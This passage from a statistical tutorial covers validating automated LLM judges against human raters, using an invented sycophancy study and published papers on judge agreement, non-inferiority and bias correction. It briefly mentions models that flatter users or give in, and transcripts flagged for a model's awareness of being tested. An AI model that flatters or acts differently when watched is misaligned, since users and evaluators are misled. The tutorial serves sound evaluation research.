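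Preregistration addresses this by recording a dated analysis plan before anyone sees the ratings. The sycophancy team's plan should name the judge and its exact prompt, the items, the target (the mean of three ratings), the exclusion rules, the main coefficient and the minimum of 0.50. A single main test then needs no correction for the other tests, provided the team bases its conclusion on that test. The team can still run other analyses and report them as exploratory.

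*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* shows how such rules work in practice. Its rules required a split-half reliability of 0.50 in the human judgements. A French benchmark reached only 0.454, so the decision rule applied to BLiMP alone. That rule required the best model to score below a three-person panel, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero. The difference was −0.077, but its interval ran from −0.304 to 0.150, so the result did not meet the rule. Without the rule, the difference might have been reported as evidence that people outperform the best model. The paper also discloses that one prompt was added after the first phase, so readers can give that prompt's results less weight.

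### Intervals and multilevel models

Gelman and colleagues object to the very idea of correcting for multiple comparisons. They argue that effects are almost never exactly zero, so guarding against a false rejection of zero is the wrong goal. In their view, researchers should worry more about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size. A correction widens the intervals but leaves the estimates unchanged, including extreme ones that chance has inflated.

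They prefer a multilevel model, which treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and moves noisy estimates towards the overall average:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average),

w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + squared standard error).

Suppose 20 correlations between judges and ratings average 0.60, and that on Fisher's z scale the true values have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. Then w is 0.5, and the model would lower an observed correlation of 0.75 to 0.68.

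Gelman and colleagues' main example is a programme for premature and underweight infants at eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites without correction, six with Benjamini and Hochberg's method, and five with Bonferroni's. The multilevel model instead pulled the sites' estimates together, on the reasonable assumption that results at one site help estimate the same programme's effect at the others.

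Their first argument is a good reason not to test a judge's correlation against zero, but it is weaker when the judge is compared with reply length or another judge. Those differences can be practically zero, and a false claim of improvement may lead a team to replace a metric that works. The model also needs a plausible common distribution for the judges. Four judges are too few to estimate its spread well, and pulling the estimate for a large new judge towards the average of three small old ones could hide a real advantage. Adding model size as a predictor would help if the study had more judges.

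Reporting ordinary 95% intervals doesn't solve the problem of multiple tests. On average, one in 20 will miss the true value, and readers tend to notice the most striking result. The team could report all 20 estimates with a multilevel adjustment and use Holm's method only for the few tests that decide whether it adopts a judge. If it wants 95% confidence that all 20 intervals contain their true values, it could use a Bonferroni correction, which makes each interval about 1.5 times as wide.

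### Picking the best judge

When a team tests many judges and reports only the best one's correlation with human ratings, that correlation tends to be too high, because the judge came first partly by happening to fit the sample. A correction for multiple tests adjusts the p-values but leaves the correlation unchanged.

Suppose 11 judges all have a true correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, and a study tests them on 40 items. On Fisher's z scale, 0.75 becomes 0.97, and the standard error for a Spearman correlation is 0.19. The largest of 11 independent normal errors averages 1.59 standard errors above zero. The expected top result is about 0.97 + 1.59 × 0.19, or 1.27, which converts back to a correlation of 0.85. The top judge would appear well ahead of the rest, although all 11 are equally good.

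In practice the inflation is smaller, because the judges score the same items against the same ratings. If the sample contains many clear-cut cases, every judge's correlation rises, and that shared luck gives no judge an advantage over the others. Only the part of the error that differs between judges affects which one wins. If the errors in two judges' correlations have a correlation of e, the expected gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − e). Using the standard large-sample formula for Pearson correlations to find e, the results are roughly:

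| Correlation between judges' scores | Correlation between errors (e) | Expected top result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items for each judge | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

In the 0.56 row, the judges correlate with one another only because each correlates with the ratings at 0.75 (0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56). Testing all the judges on the same items reduces the bias from picking the one with the highest correlation, but it doesn't make the estimate of that correlation more precise. An easy sample can still raise all 11 correlations.

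The bias also depends on how many judges perform close to the best one. In the Bloom validation by Gupta and colleagues, the best judge was well ahead of the runner-up, so selection probably added less bias than in this example. A large sample reduces the bias even more. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 samples, and 36 of them reached its required correlation of 0.80. If those samples were independent, the standard error at that level would be under 0.01, so chance could change the result only for judges very close to the threshold.

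#### Held-out validation

The remedy is to choose the judge on one set of items and measure its correlation on another. Prompt revision needs the same separation, because trying 20 versions of one prompt on the same rated replies can inflate the best result just as trying 20 judges can. Revision can also inflate it more than picking from a fixed list, because the person rewriting the prompt has seen which replies the judge got wrong. An instruction such as "do not count polite openings as flattery" may be a real improvement, or it may only reproduce one rater's odd scores on three replies.

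Arawjo notes that systems for building judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge from the data used to validate it. Bloom's team finished revising its prompts before labelling the 40 transcripts, which protects against tuning the prompts to those labels but not against selection among the 11 judges.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) faced both problems in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, a study of how to make simulated audits look more like real use. They chose their judge's configuration by comparing candidates with human labels on 65 transcripts. If they also used those transcripts to estimate the chosen judge's accuracy, the estimate would be somewhat too high. All 65 had already been flagged for awareness of being tested, so they also provide little evidence of how often a judge misses it in other transcripts. The researchers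 did use separate data to measure realism. They picked the most realistic branch of each audit by comparing it with one set of real transcripts, then reported its realism against a different set. Validating a judge also requires separate transcripts for choosing it and for estimating its accuracy.

The sycophancy team should split its data by prompt. If replies to the same prompt appeared in both parts, a judge tuned on the weak business plan would be tested on it too, which would bias the result. Using 20 prompts to choose and revise the judge would leave 40 prompts, with 200 replies, for the final test. Removing the bias is worth a slightly wider confidence interval. With the same cautious allowance for shared prompts as before, an observed correlation of 0.60 would have an interval of about 0.44 to 0.73, compared with 0.47 to 0.71 for all 300 replies.

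The team can use the test set only once. If it revises the prompt after a disappointing result, the held-out replies have become part of the tuning data, and the team needs new ones for the next test. The final test should ideally use different raters as well, since a prompt tuned to 30 people's ratings may reflect rating habits that other people don't share.

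## Whether the automated score can replace human raters

A common argument for replacing human raters with an automated judge is that the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. This standard is sensible because raters are noisy, so no judge can match them perfectly. But two mistakes make it much easier to meet than it should be. The first is comparing the judge with a panel's average rating while comparing each person only with other individuals. The second is treating the absence of a significant difference as proof that the judge and people are equally good.

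### A fair human benchmark

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* makes the first mistake. Sixteen managers rated ten pieces of AI-written business advice from 1 to 5 on four criteria, giving 40 scores per manager. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same advice, and its Spearman correlation with the managers' mean scores was 0.715. The average correlation across all 120 pairs of managers was 0.158. The study concludes that the judge follows collective opinion more consistently than any one manager follows another. Taken literally, this is wrong, because at least one pair of managers correlated at 0.88.

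The larger problem is that 0.715 is a correlation with an average of 16 people, and 0.158 is a correlation between individuals. Averaging removes much of the rater noise, so almost anyone would correlate better with the average than with a single manager. If 0.158 is the single-rater reliability r, the expected correlation between one manager and the mean of k others is

r / √( r + (1 − r)/k ).

With 15 others, this gives 0.34. An ordinary seventeenth manager would also have reached about 0.34 against the panel's mean, so by the study's reasoning, that manager would have seemed more than twice as consistent as the other 16.

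The judge can also be compared with single managers. The noise ceiling for a mean of 16 ratings is 0.87, so the judge's correlation with one manager should average about 0.715/0.87 × √0.158, or 0.33, compared with 0.158 between managers. In both comparisons, the judge's correlation is about twice a manager's, not four and a half times.

That is still a large advantage and may be real, but it is based on only ten pieces of advice. Even if all 40 scores were independent, the interval for the judge's correlation would be about 0.49 to 0.85. The managers also gave very high scores, averaging 4.58, which limits how closely their rankings can agree. The study could have calculated the fair benchmark directly by correlating each manager's scores with the mean of the other 15.

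To replace human raters, the judge must also give scores close to theirs, and it did this badly. It averaged 3.53, more than a point below the managers, and came within one point of their mean on only 57.5% of the scores. A scorer that gave everything a 4 would probably have done better, since the managers' averages for the four criteria were all between 4.45 and 4.66.

In the invented sycophancy study, it would be unfair to compare the judge's correlation of 0.60 with the 0.40 expected between two raters. A fair comparison leaves out one rater and correlates both the judge and that rater with the mean of the other two. The expected correlations are then 0.56 for the judge and 0.48 for the rater, which reduces the judge's lead from 0.20 to 0.08.

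A judge can also beat a single rater and still be less accurate than a panel. After correcting for noise, the judge's correlation with the true values is 0.73, about the same as for the mean of 1.8 raters. The mean of three raters achieves 0.82. Replacing one of the three raters with the judge would therefore not make the ranking worse, but replacing all three would. The judge's errors are also harder to average out, because it applies the same biases to every reply, whereas the differing biases of thirty raters partly cancel over many replies.

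### No significant difference is not equivalence

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) used a fairer comparison, but with too few items to support a conclusion. The benchmark measures whether models abandon a position when a user attacks the basis for holding any position, for example by arguing that the model has no stable self. GPT-4o, as the judge, labelled each answer as holding firm, partly giving in or fully giving in. People labelled 152 of the answers, including 30 that two people each labelled. With partly and fully giving in counted as one label, Cohen's kappa on those 30 was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and a person. Au and Noronha take the similarity as a sign that most errors come from ambiguous answers near the boundary rather than from a systematic failure of the judge.

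A rough standard error for kappa is

√( observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n ) / (1 − expected agreement).

The two people agreed on 70% of the 30 answers, and their kappa has a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.73. The judge's intervals are about as wide, from 0.07 to 0.74 for its lower kappa and from 0.15 to 0.79 for its higher one. One more matching label would raise a kappa by 0.07, so the judge's higher kappa is better than the human one by about one answer.

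The difference between the two kappas is somewhat more certain than these intervals suggest, because both are calculated from the same answers. If the errors in the two kappas had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.32, so the judge could be far worse or far better than a person. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take roughly 310 answers labelled by both people.

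#### Non-inferiority

The null hypothesis of an ordinary significance test is that the judge and a human rater do not differ, and a small study will usually fail to reject it. If that counted as a pass, collecting less data would make a judge more likely to pass. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the judge is worse than a human rater by at least a specified margin, and the study has to reject this for the judge to pass.

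In practice, the team calculates an interval for the judge's result minus the rater's and checks that the whole interval lies above minus the margin. A 90% interval is usual because only its lower end matters, which makes the error rate 5%. Here are three invented outcomes for the difference in correlation, with a margin of 0.05:

| 90% interval for judge minus rater | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority |
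|---|---|---|
| −0.30 to 0.34 | No significant difference | Not shown |
| −0.02 to 0.18 | No significant difference | Shown |
| −0.04 to −0.01 | Judge significantly worse | Shown |

The first row resembles the result with 30 answers. The sycophancy team would get the second row if the bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.06 for its lead of 0.08. In the third row, the judge is certainly worse, but by less than the team decided to tolerate.

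The team has to set the margin before it sees the results, since almost any judge is non-inferior if the margin is wide enough. It should base the margin on the decision at stake, for example by considering how many more sycophantic replies it could accept missing in return for cheaper ratings.

An equivalence test adds an upper limit, so it also fails a judge that does much better than a person. That makes little sense if the aim is to estimate one score per reply, but more sense if the team wants to preserve the range of human opinion, because a judge that raises agreement may be hiding real disagreement. *AltRA-Test* offers an equivalence version for this purpose.

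### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, turns these ideas into a procedure with a yes or no answer:

1. Have at least three people label a random sample of items.
2. Leave out one rater. On each item that this person labelled, measure how closely they match the remaining raters and how closely the judge does. For categories, closeness is the share of matching labels. For scores, it is the root-mean-square distance, with smaller distances better.
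3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the rater's share, and use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat this for every rater, then control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini-Yekutieli method. It is stricter than Benjamini and Hochberg's but remains valid however the tests depend on one another, and these do, because each rater's result uses the others' labels.
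6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of raters whom the judge beats. The judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

Suppose that three people each score 100 replies. Against the first, the judge is closer to the other two on 40 replies, the rater is closer on 35, and they tie on 25. The shares are 65% for the judge and 60% for the rater. With an allowance of 0.1,

t = (0.60 − 0.65 − 0.10) / 0.087 = −1.7,

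where 0.087 is the standard error of the difference. The p-value is about 0.04. If all three raters gave the same result, the judge would still fail, because three equal p-values must be no higher than 0.027 to survive the correction. With an allowance of 0.2, p falls to about 0.002 and the judge beats all three raters.

#### The cost allowance

The allowance is there because a judge is cheaper than a person. The recommended values are 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2 and no ties, a judge that comes closer than the rater on only 41% of items can pass, given enough data. A pass therefore means only that the judge is not worse than a rater by more than the allowance.

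The choice of allowance can determine whether a model passes. The first version of *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* tried a range of allowances with four language models on ten datasets. Below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset. Above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset. Giving experts the largest allowance is also debatable. Their time costs the most, but people usually hire experts because mistakes have serious consequences. The paper does accept any value that researchers can justify, and it lists the consequences of mistakes as one possible justification.

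The number of items needed also depends on the allowance. The t-test needs at least 30 items. In the experiments, which used models from the time of GPT-4o, the best judge for a dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items at an allowance of 0.2, and with 100 to 150 at 0.1. On three datasets, no number of items was enough at 0.1.

#### Rewarding the safe answer

A more serious objection for alignment work is that a judge can do well on the test by always giving the most common label. On SummEval, the dataset of rated summaries, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, while most of the judges gave it about 30% of the time. Mistral 7B gave it about as often as people did, and came at least as close as the left-out rater on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for the other judges. Over all four criteria, Mistral 7B had the best result on this measure but the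 worst Pearson correlation with the human scores, at 0.12. The paper treats Mistral 7B's strong result as a real kind of alignment that correlation misses, but also proposes reweighting the items when labels are unbalanced.

Without such a correction, a useless judge that never flags anything can pass. Suppose that 5% of replies are harmful, and that each of three raters independently flags 80% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, the judge will be closer than the left-out rater to the other two on 4.5% of replies, where the left-out rater raised a false alarm. The left-out rater will be closer on 2.6%, mostly harmful replies, and the two will tie on the rest. With 100 replies and an allowance of 0.1, t is about −4.5 for every rater, so the judge passes easily.

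The test also favours judges that compromise. If three raters give a reply 2, 2 and 8, a judge that gives it a 4 beats each of them in turn, although none of them thinks 4 is right. The paper proves that, for scores, the best possible judge always gives the raters' mean. The mean is a poor summary when people disagree for good reasons, so the test is weak on those replies too.

If the human raters disagree a lot, the test has little power and good judges fail. But a team could also recruit careless raters to make its judge look good by comparison. The paper therefore asks researchers to report the raters' expertise and agreement and, if agreement is low, to use more items and an allowance below 0.1.

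### A test for panels that change from item to item

In the invented study, a different set of three raters scores each reply, and each rater scores only about 30 replies. The alternative annotator test can handle the missing ratings, but it would need 30 t-tests with about 30 replies each. To beat half the raters after the correction, with an allowance of 0.1, the judge would have to lead each of them by roughly 32 percentage points. A judge that was only slightly better than the raters would almost certainly fail.

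*AltRA-Test*, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror developed with three others, avoids this by ignoring who gave each rating. It resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's score. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both the all-human panel and the mixed one. After many repetitions, the judge passes only if the mixed panel's alpha exceeded the all-human panel's alpha minus a margin in more than 95% of them. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − the all-human panel's alpha).

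For the invented study, alpha is about 0.40, so the margin is 0.06 and the mixed panel's alpha must be reliably above 0.34. Under the variances assumed earlier, a judge with no overall bias would raise alpha to about 0.44. If the same judge scored every reply two points too high, alpha would fall to about 0.30 and the judge would fail. The judge's Spearman correlation with the ratings would be 0.60 in both cases.

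Alpha also corrects for chance, which helps when labels are rare. Substituting the judge that never flags anything would lower the expected alpha from 0.33 to 0.15. This drop of 0.18 is far more than the permitted 0.07.

In simulations with 100 items, the test passed 88% of judges that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. In a check on real data, using images with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

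Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of up to five prompts on the same items. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

The test has two limits that matter for safety. First, the margin grows as human agreement falls, so even random labels can pass when alpha is below 0.1. The paper recommends the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Second, a judge can match a panel as a whole but misrepresent some of its members. On DICES, the set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, four judges passed against the whole pool of raters. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one judge passed in every group, and the other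 three failed among Latinx raters. With 13 tests per judge, some failures could be due to chance, but the pooled result would not have shown them in either case.

No test of this kind can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the raters.

### Using human ratings to correct the judge

A team can use both the judge and human raters to estimate how sycophantic a model is on average. The judge scores every reply, people rate a random subset, and the team uses that subset to estimate and remove the judge's bias.

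This is safer than validating a judge once and then analysing its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo found in simulations that this practice produces too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when agreement is almost perfect. A plausible reason is that small biases become easier to detect as noise falls. Suppose that two models are equally sycophantic, but the judge scores one of them 0.2 points higher on average. With 200 independent replies from each model, the team will find a significant difference about 17% of the time if the scores have a standard deviation of 2, and about half the time if it is 1. A bias of 0.2 points hardly lowers agreement, so high agreement doesn't protect against these false positives.

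#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts with the human ratings and adjusts them using the judge's scores:

estimate = human mean in the subset + w × (judge's mean for all replies − judge's mean in the subset)

Suppose the sycophancy team in the invented study also tests a new model on 2,000 prompts, and the judge's scores for the replies average 4.6. Three people rate each of 100 randomly chosen replies. Their ratings average 3.9, while the judge's scores for the same replies average 4.5, so the judge's scores for this subset are 0.6 points too high on average. The subset also seems slightly less sycophantic than the full set, since its average judge score is 0.1 points lower.

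| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores alone | 4.60 | 0.05 |
| Human ratings alone | 3.90 | 0.18 |
| Human ratings adjusted with w = 1 | 4.00 | 0.17 |
| Human ratings adjusted with w = 0.54 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

The standard errors use the variances assumed earlier. Using the judge's scores alone gives the most precise estimate, but it estimates the judge's average score rather than the average human rating. A weight of 1 subtracts the judge's average error from its overall mean, which is barely more precise than using the human ratings alone here because the judge's scores are noisy. The best weight is the slope from a regression of the human ratings on the judge's scores, which is 0.54 for this judge. If the judge's scores were unrelated to the human ratings, the slope would be close to zero and the estimate would be nearly the same as one from the human ratings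 alone.

The weight comes from the rated subset, so it can be unstable when the subset is small. In that case, Arawjo's software adjusts the weight towards a more cautious value. The software also extends the method to nine common hypothesis tests, including several based on ranks.

#### Doubly robust estimation

Kim reaches much the same estimate by treating the replies that nobody rated as missing data. For each reply, the method starts with a prediction of the human rating from the judge's score. For the replies that people did rate, it adds the prediction error, divided by the reply's probability of selection:

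estimate = ( sum of all predictions + sum over rated replies of (human rating − prediction) / probability ) / number of replies

If the team gives high-scoring replies a 50% chance of being rated and the others 5%, each error counts twice in the first group and 20 times in the second. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The team knows the probabilities are right because it sets them itself, so a biased judge can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it in large samples.

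This guarantee depends on random selection. If people rate only the replies that look interesting, or skip the long ones, the true probability of selecting each reply is unknown. The correction also applies only to the replies from which the team drew the subset. To compare two models, the team needs human ratings for both, because the judge may score one more harshly. Both methods correct averages, not single scores, so they don't help a team that uses the judge to choose which transcripts to read.

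#### How many human ratings to collect

Kim gives a formula for the number of human ratings. Let n* be the number that the team would need without a judge, N the number of replies the judge scores, and ρ² the squared correlation between human ratings and the predictions. Then the team needs

n = N / ( 1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²) ).

Adding more judge scores soon stops helping, because the number of human ratings still needed, n, can't fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), where n* is the number of human ratings the team wants to match. To match 200 human ratings, the team needs at least 60 if ρ² is 0.7, or 128 if it is 0.36, as in the invented study. With 2,000 scored replies, the team needs 65 or 133, which is already close to the minimum. A team with 100 human ratings and a ρ² of 0.7 needs about 350 scored replies to match 200 human ratings, which Kim rounds up to 400.

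The formula needs a value for ρ² from a pilot study, but a small pilot estimates it imprecisely. With 40 replies and an observed correlation of 0.60, the interval for ρ² runs from about 0.13 to 0.59, so the number of human ratings needed in place of 200 could be anywhere from 87 to 177. Planning for a ρ² near the low end of its interval is safer.

Arawjo's minimum of 15 human labels is the fewest with which the statistics work at all, so it shouldn't be treated as a target. In the example above, the standard error would be about 0.38 points with 15 rated replies, instead of 0.15.

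Arawjo's cut-offs for ρ² are 0.4 for a worthwhile judge and 0.2 for one too poor to use, but they are hard to apply without knowing how many people rate each reply. For the invented judge, ρ² is 0.36 against the mean of three ratings but only 0.22 against a single rating, which makes the judge look barely usable. Yet if the team spread its 300 ratings over 300 replies, one each, the standard error would fall from 0.15 to 0.12, because the human ratings would contribute more even though the judge would contribute less. ρ² is therefore a guide to how much a judge adds, but a poor way to choose between designs.

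### When to collect new human ratings

A validation applies only to the judge, instructions and kind of reply that were tested. Some changes to these require new human ratings, while others require only a new calculation.

If the team switches to a newer judge or revises the judge prompt, it can reuse the human ratings, because they describe the replies rather than the judge. It only needs to have the new judge score the same 300 replies and repeat the analysis. The old ratings stop being a fair test if the team used them to choose or tune the judge, or published them early enough for the new judge to have trained on them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* lists the second problem as a possible weakness of its own experiments, because some of the models may have trained on popular public datasets such as SummEval and MT-Bench.

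Providers can also change a model without changing its name. To catch this, the team can rescore a fixed set of replies at the start of each round. If the scores change by more than they usually do between runs, the team should repeat the validation before using the judge.

Evaluating a new model requires new ratings, because the judge may make different mistakes on its replies. Under the variances assumed earlier, rating only about 45 independent replies once each would give an 80% chance of detecting a large shift of one point in the judge's average error. Detecting a half-point shift would take more than four times as many.

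A new topic or behaviour needs a full validation. In the *AltRA-Test* experiments, all 11 text judges passed at rating restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive a text was. Performance can differ almost as much within one task. In the older experiments with the alternative annotator test, every judge that could read images passed on the colours of skin lesions, but they struggled with the shapes. A judge that recognises flattery may likewise miss when a model gives in on a point of fact.

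| What changes | Can the old ratings be reused? | New ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Yes, unless the judge was tuned or trained on them | None, or a fresh test set |
| The model under evaluation | Only for comparison | A random sample of its replies |
| The topic, language or behaviour | No | A full validation |
| The rating instructions or the intended panel | No | A full validation under the new standard |
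| How common the behaviour is | Partly | Enough to re-estimate errors at the cut-off |

A team that corrects its judge in every round, using human ratings of a random subset of replies, already does much of this checking. Each round gives a new estimate of the judge's bias on the current replies, and a change of judge or model shows up as a change in that estimate. With 100 replies per round, each rated by three people, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.17 points, so a shift smaller than about half a point between two rounds could easily be chance.
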